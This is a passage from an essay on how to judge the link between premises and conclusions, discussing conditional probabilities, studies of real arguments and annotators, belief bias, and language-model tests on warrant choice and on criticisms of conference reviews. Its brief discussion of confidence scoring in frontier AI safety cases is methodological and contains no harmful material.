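A deductivist could assign a probability to the argument's associated conditional and assess it like any other premise. Adding the conditional does not improve the argument, but its probability might still seem a reasonable measure of the link between premises and conclusion. Whether it is one depends on what "if" means in the conditional.

In the logician's sense, often called the material conditional, "if P then C" is false only when P is true and C is false. The probability of that combination is the probability of P multiplied by the probability that C is false given P. The conditional is true in every other case, so:

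Pr(if P then C) = 1 − Pr(P) × (1 − Pr(C given P))

In a town where it snows on 10 of every 100 winter nights and the school closes after 2 of those 10, "It snowed last night, so the school will be closed" is a weak argument, because the school stays open after 8 of the 10 snowy nights. But the conditional "if it snowed last night, the school will be closed" is false on only 8 mornings in 100, so its probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. It counts as true on the other 90 mornings because there was no snow. An evaluator who scores the conditional as a premise will therefore give a very weak link a very high mark, and the mark will rise as the stated premises become less plausible.

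The conditional's probability exceeds the probability of C given P by (1 − Pr(P)) × (1 − Pr(C given P)), which is 0.72 in this example. If the premises are certain, the first factor is zero and the two probabilities are equal. Someone who sees snow should therefore lower the probability of the conditional from 0.92 to 0.2. Because seeing snow changes the conditional's probability, an evaluator can't multiply the original probabilities of the two premises to find how likely they are to be true together. That would give 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.09, but snow and a closed school occur together on only 2 mornings in 100.

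Most people probably do not use "if" in the logician's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* explains, "if A then B" in that sense follows from "not A", and also from "B", whatever A and B are about. So anyone who denies "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" must believe in God. Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, argues that the truth of an ordinary conditional cannot depend only on whether its parts are true. According to Crupi and Iacona (2021), in *Probability, Evidential Support, and the Logic of Conditionals*, the widely accepted replacement is the probability of the second part given the first, though they put more weight on whether the first part is evidence for the second. A judge rating "if it snowed, the school is closed" could reasonably answer 0.92 or 0.2, depending on which of these the judge measured,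 and we could not tell which from the number alone.

It is safer to ask the judge, "Suppose the premises are true. How likely is the conclusion?" and then to ask how likely the conclusion would be if the premises were false. The second question matters in cases like Ulan Bator, where both answers are close to 1 and the premises add no support. The wording also matters in prover-estimator debate, an AI debate protocol in which one system assigns probabilities to claims that another has proposed.

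Deductivists can use probabilities without making this mistake. *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* (2017) keeps the inference deductive, assigns probabilities to the premises, and calculates the lowest and highest probabilities the conclusion could have. In the school example, a 0.1 probability of snow and a 0.2 probability of closure given snow allow the probability of closure to be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.92, because the premises don't specify how often the school closes on the other 90 mornings. The misleading score of 0.92 is thus the highest probability the conclusion could have, and the wide range shows that the argument establishes little about how likely closure is.

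### Several links in a row

Doubt builds up over the steps of an argument, just as it does over a list of added premises. Suppose the first premise is certain and each step makes the next claim 95 per cent probable, given that everything before it is true. The probability that ten such steps all hold is 0.95^10, or about 0.6, and after fourteen steps it is below one half. An evaluator who finds each step convincing can therefore end up accepting a conclusion that the argument leaves in serious doubt. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, so its probability after ten steps is at least about 0.6.

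Theophrastus' rule, an older principle that Walton defends, implies that doubt does not build up in this way. It holds that a chain of deductively linked arguments makes its conclusion at least as strong as the weakest link. Ten steps at 95 per cent would then leave the conclusion at 95 per cent or more. Hahn and Oaksford reply with an example from physics. Scientists infer that electrons exist from three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber, because such tracks are signatures of electrons. But the tracks can be signatures of electrons only if electrons exist, so this interpretation can never be more probable than the conclusion it supports. If an argument were only as strong as its weakest link, no experiment of this kind could make anyone more confident that electrons exist. On the Bayesian account it can, because the tracks are more likely if electrons exist than if they do not.

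### Are the probabilities hidden premises?

The likelihood ratio of 4 in the drug example depends on assumptions that the arguer did not state but the listener has to accept, such as that the laboratory did not mix up its samples and that a drug that harms the test animals would harm people. A deductivist could fairly say that these are the missing premises, and that the Bayesian has only combined them into a number, where nobody can inspect them.

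The Bayesian can reply that relying on a belief does not require listing it. A deductivist's list also has to rule out every exception that nobody has thought of. The listener's estimate already allows for unknown exceptions, which are partly why it is 80 per cent and not 100. When somebody raises a particular doubt, the listener can consider it explicitly. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* describes how this works for different kinds of objection. An undercutting objection makes the premise irrelevant, so belief in the conclusion returns to where it started. If the listener learns that the laboratory contaminated every sample, belief goes back from 0.63 to 0.3. A rebutting objection, such as a better trial that found the drug harmless, can push belief below 0.3. The same treatment covers the critical questions attached to argument schemes, many of which concern such alternative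 explanations.

This reply seems right about a single person forming a judgement, but less helpful when people disagree. Hahn and Oaksford say that if two people rate the strength of the same argument differently, they must differ about more than their initial belief in the conclusion. To find out what else they differ about, they will have to explain their figures to each other, and their explanations will look very much like warrants or hidden premises.

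Hahn and Oaksford see it as a strength that the result depends on what people already believe. An argument against abortion that assumes a fetus is a living human being will be more convincing to somebody who already believes this than to somebody who does not. People who start with different probabilities will come to agree if they see enough suitable evidence, unless one of them started at exactly 0 or 1.

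Walton and Ennis object that the method requires more precise numbers than anyone has. Hahn and Oaksford answer that an evaluator can use a rough five-point scale, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", and check whether a finer one would make any difference. In the drug example, any likelihood ratio between 3 and 5 gives the listener a probability between 0.56 and 0.68 that the drug is toxic. Anywhere in that range, the drug is probably toxic and can't be called safe.

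### Confidence in AI safety cases

Some engineers already assign numbers to the strength of links. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, take a deductivist view. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they hold that if the supporting claims only "strongly suggest" the main one, the step is either fallacious or incomplete, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. They therefore add a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is sound.

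One part of the argument is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This rests on three claims: detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case five, and shutdown one. These add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends, and that condition is the side-claim. Each of the three claims also has its own evidence and side-claim. Barrett and colleagues scored the three pieces of evidence and the four side-claims alike, using illustrative figures between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of about 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, and gives a confidence of zero because they total more than 1. To reach 95 per cent overall, each of the seven would need a score of about 99.3 per cent, and this is only a small part of a full safety case.

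Multiplying assumes that the side-claims are independent of the claims they accompany, so the problem with conditionals arises here too. On the illustrative figures, the three claims about timing have only a 0.22 chance of all being true. An assessor who read the side-claim as "if all three are true, the AI will be offline within seven days", in the logician's sense, could give it a probability of 0.83 while believing that the AI would be offline in time in only one in five of the cases where all three are true. Barrett and colleagues worded their side-claim as a claim about delays, which an assessor can judge separately.

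Barrett and colleagues call doubts about a safety case "defeaters", and distinguish those that challenge a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. They recommend resolving any defeater of an inference first, because until then the claim it affects, and everything that depends on that claim, counts as unsupported whatever its score. After that, the scores can help a team decide what to work on. In their illustration, answering the concern that attacks can go undetected for weeks raises overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the concern that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure raises it only to 0.20.

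Barrett and colleagues got their scores by having 50 instances of a language model play different experts and estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold up. On 100 general forecasting questions, this panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. Its estimates for the defeaters varied little between runs, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view.

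Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures for any large argument and take little account of its structure. They now give the inference its own factor. With 0.8 for the supporting claim, 0.9 for the side-claim and 0.95 for the inference, confidence in the conclusion is 0.684. They also allow separate lines of support to reduce doubt. If testing leaves a 5 per cent doubt and an independent analysis of the code leaves 10 per cent, together they leave only 0.5 per cent. But if the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the two are independent and sufficient, overall confidence falls to just under 90 per cent. They say that side-claims could logically be ordinary premises, but they keep them separate because that is often where the main doubts are.

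Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, come closest to the Bayesian account. They represent each warrant as two judgements about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. Neither judgement is a premise, and each divides into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their example, every link has a belief of 0.95 when its premise is true. Belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even with complete confidence in all the evidence, so the whole shortfall comes from the links. They warn that some of their calculations assume the evidence is independent, an assumption that often fails in practice, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset.

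Developers do not always provide such an assessment. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing their own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no analysis of how much confidence the safety case's claims needed. The reviewers did not try to supply one, because they thought confidence is mostly worth assessing once an argument is logically sound and its defeaters have been dealt with, and this argument met neither condition.

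## What studies of real arguments and of people show

Safety engineers' method requires them to write out their side-claims, but callers to radio programmes follow no such rule. In *The Culture of Spoken Arguments*, Hitchcock (2009) studied how some callers got from their reasons to their conclusions.

Hitchcock chose ten phone-in programmes broadcast in and around Hamilton, Ontario. For each programme, he used a random number generator to pick five starting times over nine weeks in the spring of 2003, and an assistant taped from each starting time to the end of the show. The two of them then looked for the first inference by a caller on each tape, usually working separately, and Hitchcock decided when they disagreed. Thirteen of the 50 planned recordings yielded no inferences: five were of a programme that turned out to be a business report, two would have fallen on Good Friday, and on six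 nobody drew a conclusion from a reason. The other 37 recordings gave 39 inferences, because one speaker offered three arguments for the same conclusion. Eleven of the 37 concerned the war in Iraq, which began during those weeks. Hitchcock compared the 39 inferences with the 50 in *Sampling scholarly arguments* (2001), which he had drawn at random from the English-language books in a university library.

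Hitchcock wrote down each premise and conclusion almost word for word, then looked for the most plausible covering generalisation and decided whether it was acceptable. If it was, he asked whether it held always, in most cases, or in all but exceptional circumstances. One caller, discussing a married woman who wanted to go to dance clubs without her husband, said that people at clubs find out whether they still have sex appeal, and concluded that the wife wanted to feel younger again. Hitchcock classified this as a bad inference to a possible explanation, since the wife might equally have wanted to go because she liked dancing.

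The table shows how the inferences in both samples came out.

| Hitchcock's verdict on the link | Phone-ins | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Valid because of its form | 4 (10%) | 3 (6%) |
| Valid because of what the words mean, or covered by a generalisation true in most cases | 6 (15%) | 8 (16%) |
| Covered by a generalisation that is true as a matter of fact, or correct as a norm | 4 (10%) | 17 (34%) |
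| Covered by a generalisation that holds unless there are exceptional circumstances | 10 (26%) | 9 (18%) |
| No acceptable generalisation | 15 (38%) | 13 (26%) |

In a later chapter Hitchcock puts the share of valid arguments at 6 per cent for the books and 7.7 per cent for the phone-ins. The phone-in figure would be three out of 39, but the 2009 paper counts four. Both percentages leave out arguments that are valid because of what their words mean, such as Hitchcock's "Kim is a woman, so she is not a bachelor". Three phone-in inferences were of this kind, one of them only after Hitchcock had added a premise. Adding the other two to the 2009 paper's four makes six of the 39 valid as stated, or about 15 per cent, which is still a small minority.

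The arguments in the middle rows matter more to the disagreement between deductivists and their critics. About half of the phone-in inferences and two thirds of those in books were not valid by form but had, in Hitchcock's judgement, an acceptable generalisation behind them. A deductivist has to say that nearly all of these were incomplete. Hitchcock had to add a fact from the context in only five of the 37 phone-in passages and 13 of the 50 from books, such as the fact that after 19 March the United States was at war with Iraq and Canada was not. Aristotle's explanation, that speakers omit what everybody knows, fits these cases well, but they are a minority. Scholars relied on unstated facts about twice as often as callers did, which is a little surprising because scholars have time to revise.

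The one argument from a book that gave Hitchcock trouble does seem to be missing a premise. *Toulmin's Warrants* quotes it from an early eighteenth-century dialogue about church ceremonies. Philatheus tells Timotheus that he is in the wrong, because the superstitious are those who falsely say that God has commanded things. The reason is a definition and the conclusion is about Timotheus, and they have no term in common. A reader has to supply the accusation that Timotheus says such things. Any evaluator would add that premise, whatever their theory.

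### How much the samples can bear

Jacobs (2009), in *Commentary on David Hitchcock's "The Culture of Spoken Arguments"*, welcomes the study but doubts that it tests Hitchcock's theory. Hitchcock's method worked on every phone-in inference, which he took as evidence that the theory applies to everyday speech. Jacobs answers that the procedure could hardly have failed, because it admits only passages with a stated reason and conclusion, and any sensible passage of that sort will have some common topic to generalise about. A harder and more informative test would be whether two people working separately write down the same generalisation, or whether ordinary speakers pick it out from several alternatives.

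Jacobs also asks what we can learn from the 15 bad phone-in inferences. The callers may have reasoned badly, or Hitchcock may have found the wrong generalisation. One woman argued that school boards were "cooking the books" by telling weak pupils not to take standardised tests. Her evidence was that her son's school had wanted to move him up a year, for his emotional well-being, after he had missed much of grade five. She insisted that he repeat the year, and he was now thriving. If she was generalising from one child to the school boards, her argument is as bad as Hitchcock rates it in his table. If she meant that a school willing to promote an unprepared child will probably hide weak results in other ways, the argument is somewhat better, though I would not put much weight on it. Only she could have told us which she meant, and she may not have known.

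Hitchcock concedes that another person might well have classified the inferences differently, and warns against generalising from one region's phone-ins in one spring. Jacobs adds that the books and the phone-ins differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much about writing and speech. Books are planned and reviewed, and callers are mostly responding to a host's question about politics. Still, the finding that few arguments are valid by form seems fairly safe, because checking form takes much less judgement than checking whether a generalisation is acceptable. Hitchcock's count of how many of the rest are good is an opinion, reached with a method Hitchcock designed.

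Neither sample provides much evidence about arguments whose conclusion is missing, which are common online. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) examined web texts on subjects such as homeschooling and prayer in schools, and found that 48 per cent of the main claims were implicit. When the main claim is implicit, a reader has to work out what the writer is arguing for before asking whether it follows. Levi found the same difficulty in Govier's reading of Hardin.

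### Do people supply the same connection?

Computational linguists have come close to the check that Jacobs asked for, because they need examples of hidden premises to train and test their programs. In *Fill the Gap!* (2016), Filip Boltužić and Jan Šnajder had annotators write the premises that connect the claims in 125 pairs from online debates. According to *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019), Boltužić and Šnajder gave no further instructions, and the annotators differed substantially in their wording and in how many premises they supplied.

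Vague instructions must explain some of this disagreement. Researchers can make people agree on the number of premises by fixing it. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) used a single sentence for each argument. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* allowed several, because one sentence might not fill the gap, and looked for unstated knowledge between neighbouring statements as well as between a claim and its reasons. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, had a language model bridge a premise and a claim in either one step or six. If the number of hidden premises depends on the researchers' choices, it is hard to believe that the argument itself contains a definite number.

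Clearer instructions would probably not remove all the variation, since many different statements can connect the same reason to the same conclusion. Suppose three annotators read the marijuana argument. One writes that a drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. Another writes that the law should treat similar drugs alike, and adds that danger is the similarity that matters. The third writes that only a drug's danger could justify banning it. A researcher who compared their wording or counted their premises would record a disagreement. But the annotators might all accept one another's premises and think the argument is good. To find out, the researcher would have to show each annotator what the others wrote and ask whether they accept it.

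Singh and colleagues (2022) found that they could collect good connections from crowd workers on a large scale and at a reasonable cost for *IRAC*, a collection of implicit reasoning. This is compatible with the variation that Boltužić and Šnajder observed, because a reader can judge a connection to be good even if they would probably have written a different one.

The variation in the annotators' answers is some evidence that these arguments had no single hidden premise, as Hitchcock and the wombat example would lead us to expect. But people can agree that a conclusion follows while explaining it differently, so the variation is not evidence that the arguments had no link between premises and conclusion. The annotators were also reading other people's claims, so we cannot learn from their answers what the writers had in mind.

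Such exercises also call for care because an annotator asked to connect two claims will generally find a way to do it, whether or not the second follows from the first. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* exploits this by pairing each warrant with a similar and equally plausible-sounding one that leads to the opposite claim. In the marijuana argument, the comparison favours legalising marijuana if the added premise is "the law is right to allow alcohol", but favours banning both if "right" is changed to "wrong". Anybody can write either premise, so having written one is no reason to think that the conclusion follows, unless there is also a reason to believe the premise.

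### Agreeing on the kind of argument

Assigning an argument to a scheme should be easier than writing a premise, because the annotator only has to choose from a list. Elena Musi, Debanjan Ghosh and Smaranda Muresan (2016), in *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes*, gave 30 persuasive essays to several annotators with minimal training. They then revised the guidelines and had trained annotators redo the ten essays with the lowest agreement. Agreement improved significantly, and they concluded that the task needs highly trained annotators. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the ten lowest essays out of 30 will usually include some with low agreement by chance, but training plausibly helped.

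Jacky Visser and colleagues (2021), including Douglas Walton, had more success in *Annotating Argument Schemes*. They labelled arguments from the televised debates of the 2016 American election, once with Walton's schemes and once with a rival classification, and report a kappa of about 0.7 for each. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.7 is fairly good. People who have learned a classification and follow a written procedure can evidently apply it in much the same way.

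How useful this is depends on the classification. In Hitchcock's phone-in sample, a third of the inferences belonged to a single type, in which someone argues from facts to what people should do. Evaluators could easily agree that the marijuana argument also belongs to this type, but that would not help anyone decide whether marijuana should be legal. Hitchcock found no obvious way to divide the 13 inferences of this type into more specific schemes. Even if two evaluators choose the same narrow scheme, they may answer its critical questions differently.

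### When people already believe the conclusion

The studies described so far concern what people write when asked for a connection or a label. Psychologists have more often asked people only to judge whether a conclusion follows, and the best-known result is that believing or disbelieving the conclusion influences their judgment.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave people short formal arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. In one, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it does not follow, because the premises allow cigarettes to be the only addictive things. Across the experiments, people accepted 71 per cent of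 invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10 per cent when it was unbelievable. For valid arguments, the figures were 89 and 56 per cent. On average, believability raised acceptance by 47 percentage points and validity raised it by 32.

Psychologists still disagree about why belief distorts people's judgments of validity. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argued that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" without making them any worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If so, belief affects only how much support people require before calling an argument valid.

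Belief bias gives deductivists little support, even though it seems to count against trusting direct judgement. Participants in the belief-bias studies were given all the premises explicitly and told to consider only whether the conclusion followed, so they were in the same position as an evaluator who has finished reconstructing an argument. Reconstruction may even give belief another way to affect the judgement, because an evaluator who likes the conclusion can choose a more generous unstated premise.

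Everyday arguments may work differently from syllogisms. *Belief Bias in Informal Reasoning* (Thompson and Evans, 2012) compared syllogisms with two informal tasks, rating the strength of arguments and considering conclusions drawn from samples of different sizes. People who showed a strong belief bias on one task were not especially likely to show it on another, so belief bias does not seem to be a single tendency. On the informal tasks, belief in the conclusion had a strong effect on how people rated the argument but a relatively weak effect on the justifications they gave. This suggests that the reasons people state for a verdict are not always what produced it. An evaluator who is asked for a warrant may therefore give a respectable one while the verdict stays as biased as it was.

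It is also less clear that belief should not affect such ratings. If participants take "How strong is this argument?" to mean "How convinced are you now?", their prior beliefs should affect their answers, as Hahn and Oaksford would expect. They would be making a mistake only if their beliefs also affected how much they thought the argument should change anybody's mind, and a single rating can't separate that judgment from how convinced they are.

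### Students, scientists and training

In *Judging the Plausibility of Arguments in Scientific Texts*, von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2016) had psychology students and working psychologists think aloud while they judged short arguments and identified common fallacies. The students found both tasks harder. They tended to rely on intuition and their own opinions, while the psychologists paid more attention to whether the argument was internally consistent.

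This separates judging an argument from agreeing with it, and shows that people differ in how well they do so. But the scientists also knew more psychology, had read many more papers, and belonged to a group selected partly for being good at this, so their better performance may not have come from putting the connection into words. Thinking aloud reveals what people can report, which may be only part of what they rely on, as the results of Thompson and Evans suggest.

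Training studies can give better evidence about causes. Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009), in *Improving Students' Evaluation of Informal Arguments*, found that college and high school students were poor at judging the quality of two-clause arguments, each made up of a claim and a reason for it. A tutorial on how to evaluate arguments improved their performance overall, but to get better at evaluating the connection between the claim and the reason, they also needed immediate feedback while they practised.

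The result bears on the choice between stating a rule and judging each case. The tutorial did not work for links without the feedback, which supports the conclusion that explaining the principles was not enough. Students apparently had to make judgements and find out at once which were wrong, much as people learn to hear that "She have left" is ungrammatical. But they received the feedback in addition to the tutorial, which also taught the structure of arguments and careful attention to exactly what the claim said, so the study leaves open whether feedback alone would have been enough. The conclusion also depends on the experimenters having the right answers, which is reasonable for arguments this short and carefully chosen, but much less so for the marijuana argument.

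### Argument mapping

Students of argument mapping learn to draw an argument as a diagram, usually with claims in boxes and lines showing which claims support which. To draw the lines, they have to decide what is supposed to support what, and they may notice that something else is needed.

Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*, studied a 12-week university seminar built around argument mapping. Every week students mapped excerpts from philosophy papers with software, completed problem sets and received individual feedback. They improved more than a comparison group on the logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, by 0.71 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Markers who did not know which students had taken the seminar also scored the seminar students' final essays 0.87 standard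 deviations higher than those of students from a parallel lecture course, though the interval was wide (0.26 to 1.48).

These are large effects for a one-term course, but their cause is hard to identify. Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random, so the seminar may have attracted people who were readier to improve. Those who took it also got a small class, demanding reading, weekly practice and personal comments on their work. Any of these might raise scores without any diagrams, and Larson and colleagues give some reason to think the comments did. The study supports the claim that a course of this kind can improve reasoning, with some allowance for who chose to take it, but it does not show that mapping caused the improvement, much less that finding hidden premises did.

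The admission test does not separate the skills either. Some of its questions ask which assumption an argument depends on, others ask what is wrong with the reasoning, and others ask which new fact would strengthen or weaken it. A higher total therefore does not show whether a student got better at stating what is missing, at noticing that a conclusion does not follow, or at both. A more useful experiment for this question would give all the students the same arguments, practice and feedback, and vary only whether they had to write down the connection between premises and conclusion before judging whether the conclusion follows.

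### What happens when the unstated part is stated

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes an analysis of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Some slogans only suggested contestable claims, such as that the Left would bring in property taxes or open the borders, and voters mostly did not challenge them. When pilot versions of the slogans stated the same claims explicitly, people immediately resisted them and found them implausible.

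This fits Shecaira's worry that listeners accept terse arguments because they don't see the doubtful part. It also gives some reason to think that stating a hidden premise changes how people react to it. But the suggestion in a slogan is often what the campaign wants people to believe, rather than a step from a stated reason to a conclusion, so the result may not apply to premises that fill a gap in an argument. Resistance also doesn't show that people were judging better. A voter might reject an explicit claim about taxes because it is false, or because it sounds like propaganda when stated outright. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to include some unstated claims that are true and see whether people resisted those too.

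## What tests of language models show

Language models are convenient subjects for the comparison that the studies of students left open. An experimenter can ask a model to judge an argument with and without its hidden premises written out, and the model, unlike a person, can judge the second version with no memory of the first. However, something that helps a model may not help a person.

### Choosing between two warrants

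The task from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* became a public competition in 2018. A model is given a reason, a claim and two warrants, and must pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. Feng and Hunter (2026) give an example in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*. The reason is that readers' comments add a lot to an article, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. The right warrant is that they are "a welcome distraction from my work", and the wrong one is that they "always distract me".

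In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that Google's language model BERT, given a reason and a claim, chose the correct one of two warrants up to 77 per cent of the time. People with no special training averaged only three points higher. But BERT still reached 71 per cent when given the warrants without the reason or the claim. Nobody can tell which warrant supports a claim without seeing the claim, so BERT must have been relying on the wording. Words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct warrants than in the wrong ones.

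Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of each item, with the opposite claim and the other warrant as the right answer. Each warrant is now right exactly as often as it is wrong, so a model can't tell whether a warrant is right from its wording alone. Every model they tested fell to chance accuracy.

Newer models score higher on the 2018 task. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on examples from that task. The smaller scored 86.5 per cent and the larger 91.7 per cent, compared with 71.7 and 70.0 per cent for two general-purpose Qwen models without this training. The training evidently taught the models something, but it could have been the same word cues that BERT used, so a score of 92 per cent on the original items is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.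 All these models are small and Alibaba has since released newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can judge arguments, because one of the two warrants always fits and the model never has to determine whether that warrant is true.

### Judging a criticism whole or premise by premise

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether stating hidden premises helps. It used the weaknesses that reviewers listed in papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours checking these criticisms against the papers, with three students on each paper. The dataset contains 422 criticisms that give at least one reason and so count as arguments. Ryu and colleagues call a criticism misinformed if it is incorrect or rests on an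 incorrect premise.

The students first rated how correct each criticism was as a whole, from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant misinformed. In earlier discussions, Ryu and colleagues had noticed that people's ratings diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or assumed something false. They therefore built an engine that rewrites each criticism as a list of stated and hidden premises, about four on average, and the students rated those too. In this second rating, a criticism counted as misinformed if any of its premises scored 1 or 2.

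Language models rated the same criticisms in both ways, and the table compares their ratings with the students'. F1 combines the share of a model's "misinformed" verdicts that the students agreed with and the share of the students' "misinformed" verdicts that the model found. A perfect F1 score is 1. Kappa measures agreement on the full five-point scale. In the premise-by-premise column, kappa is based on an average of the premise ratings, excluding trivially true premises.

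| Model | F1, whole | F1, by premise | Kappa, whole | Kappa, by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.157 | 0.462 | 0.120 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.481 | 0.182 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.466 | 0.124 | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.176 |

Agreement rose and F1 more than doubled for all four models, but agreement was still modest. When GPT-5 worked premise by premise, the students agreed with 42 per cent of its "misinformed" verdicts, and it found 57 per cent of the criticisms they had marked as misinformed.

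Ryu and colleagues take the rise as proof that judging premises works better than judging criticisms whole. But they compared the models' ratings of whole criticisms with the students' ratings of whole criticisms, and the models' ratings of premises with the students' ratings of premises. The models may have judged better, or the students' premise ratings may have been easier to match.

F1 also depends on how common misinformed criticisms are. A judge that flags half of all criticisms at random has an F1 of about 0.09 if 5 per cent are misinformed and about 0.23 if 15 per cent are. Counting a criticism as misinformed when any one of four premises is wrong could easily make the label more common, which would raise F1 without any improvement in the judge. This is unlikely to fully explain the rise in F1, because kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, rose as well.

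The students also skipped the premises of any criticism whose reconstruction they rated below 4 out of 5 for faithfulness. The premise-by-premise figures therefore cover only criticisms that the engine reconstructed faithfully, which may also be the clearer ones. A cleaner experiment would include every criticism and test both methods against the students' verdicts on the whole criticisms.

Part of the gain is probably real, because a shared list of premises makes a student and a model answer the same questions, whereas they can react to different parts of a vague criticism. This is useful for finding out where people disagree, but it may not lead to a better verdict on what the reviewer wrote.

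Judging an argument piece by piece can also make a model too literal. One reviewer complained that a method merely used the prompt "let's do this step by step". All three students gave this premise full marks, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 2 because the actual prompt was "Let's think step by step".

Ryu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-235B, for eight models in all. Developers have since released stronger successors to all eight. Ryu and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because they thought the task depended more on evidence than on long reasoning. Current models usually reason first, and may already divide a criticism into parts when asked for a single verdict. If so, giving them the parts would help less today.

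### Where the associated conditional comes back

The engine has to produce reconstructions that are valid and faithful. A language model writes out the premises and translates them into logical formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it does not, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again. Once the argument is valid, the engine translates the formulas back into English, and another model call judges whether they match the original.

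When Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly rewrote the reconstructions, all of them were valid, and people rated their faithfulness to what the reviewer had said at 4.5 out of 5 on average. When the same model had only one attempt, 90 per cent were valid but faithfulness averaged 2.9. Valid reconstructions were therefore fairly easy to produce, but making them faithful took repeated correction, as Govier's comparison with a portrait would suggest.

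One of the published examples shows what the engine adds to make an argument valid. A reviewer says that a paper lacks insights on whether its method can break down unfamiliar problems and on what makes the model assemble the final answer correctly. The engine's final version adds the premise that a paper which fails to provide insights on key questions lacks insights on key questions, which is obviously true but uninformative. The engine also drops the complaint about assembling the answer, because the other complaint is enough to prove the conclusion. Ryu and colleagues count the result as faithful, but an author who replied only to this version would have answered half of the criticism.

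The other example concerns ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. A reviewer finds ReAct "slightly less impressive" because a rival method often beats it and the best results come from combining the two. The engine adds the premise that if all this is true, ReAct by itself is slightly less impressive. This is close to the associated conditional, so a student who rates it is directly judging whether the reviewer's reasons support the conclusion, although it is labelled a premise on the form. Some ratings in the premise-by-premise column are therefore direct judgements of links.

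### Detecting the fallacy first

The 2026 study by Ryu and colleagues extends the engine to arguments of any kind, including those in newspaper columns and debating handbooks. It turns inductive arguments, analogies, inferences to an explanation and arguments that fit Walton's schemes into valid arguments by adding a premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This method is open to the triviality objection as an account of what makes these arguments good, but it gives every argument a uniform format, which is useful for making training data.

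The order of the engine's steps matters more for the dispute about hidden premises. The original engine could make any argument valid, so it could not faithfully represent a bad inference. The new version therefore looks for fallacies before it reconstructs the argument. If it finds a formal fallacy, it leaves the argument invalid and skips the solver's check. A language model first judges whether the conclusion follows, and that judgment determines which premises the engine adds, whereas Thomas's students were supposed to work in the opposite order.

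Removing the direct judgement step made the reconstructions worse, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which compared versions of the engine with and without it. Leaving ties aside, the model preferred the version without the step in 26 per cent of cases with formal fallacies, 33 per cent with informal fallacies and 44 per cent with no fallacy. So direct judgement seems to help reconstruction most where the inference is bad, though the same model produced and judged the reconstructions.

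The verdict at this stage can determine whether an argument counts as good. In one example, someone argues that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about moral questions, and that they do disagree widely, so there are none. The engine treats this as a formal fallacy, like the argument about Charles's graphite stains, and leaves it invalid. If the engine instead read it as an inference to the best explanation of moral disagreement, it would add a conditional that makes the argument valid. The same words allow both readings, and the solver cannot determine which to choose.

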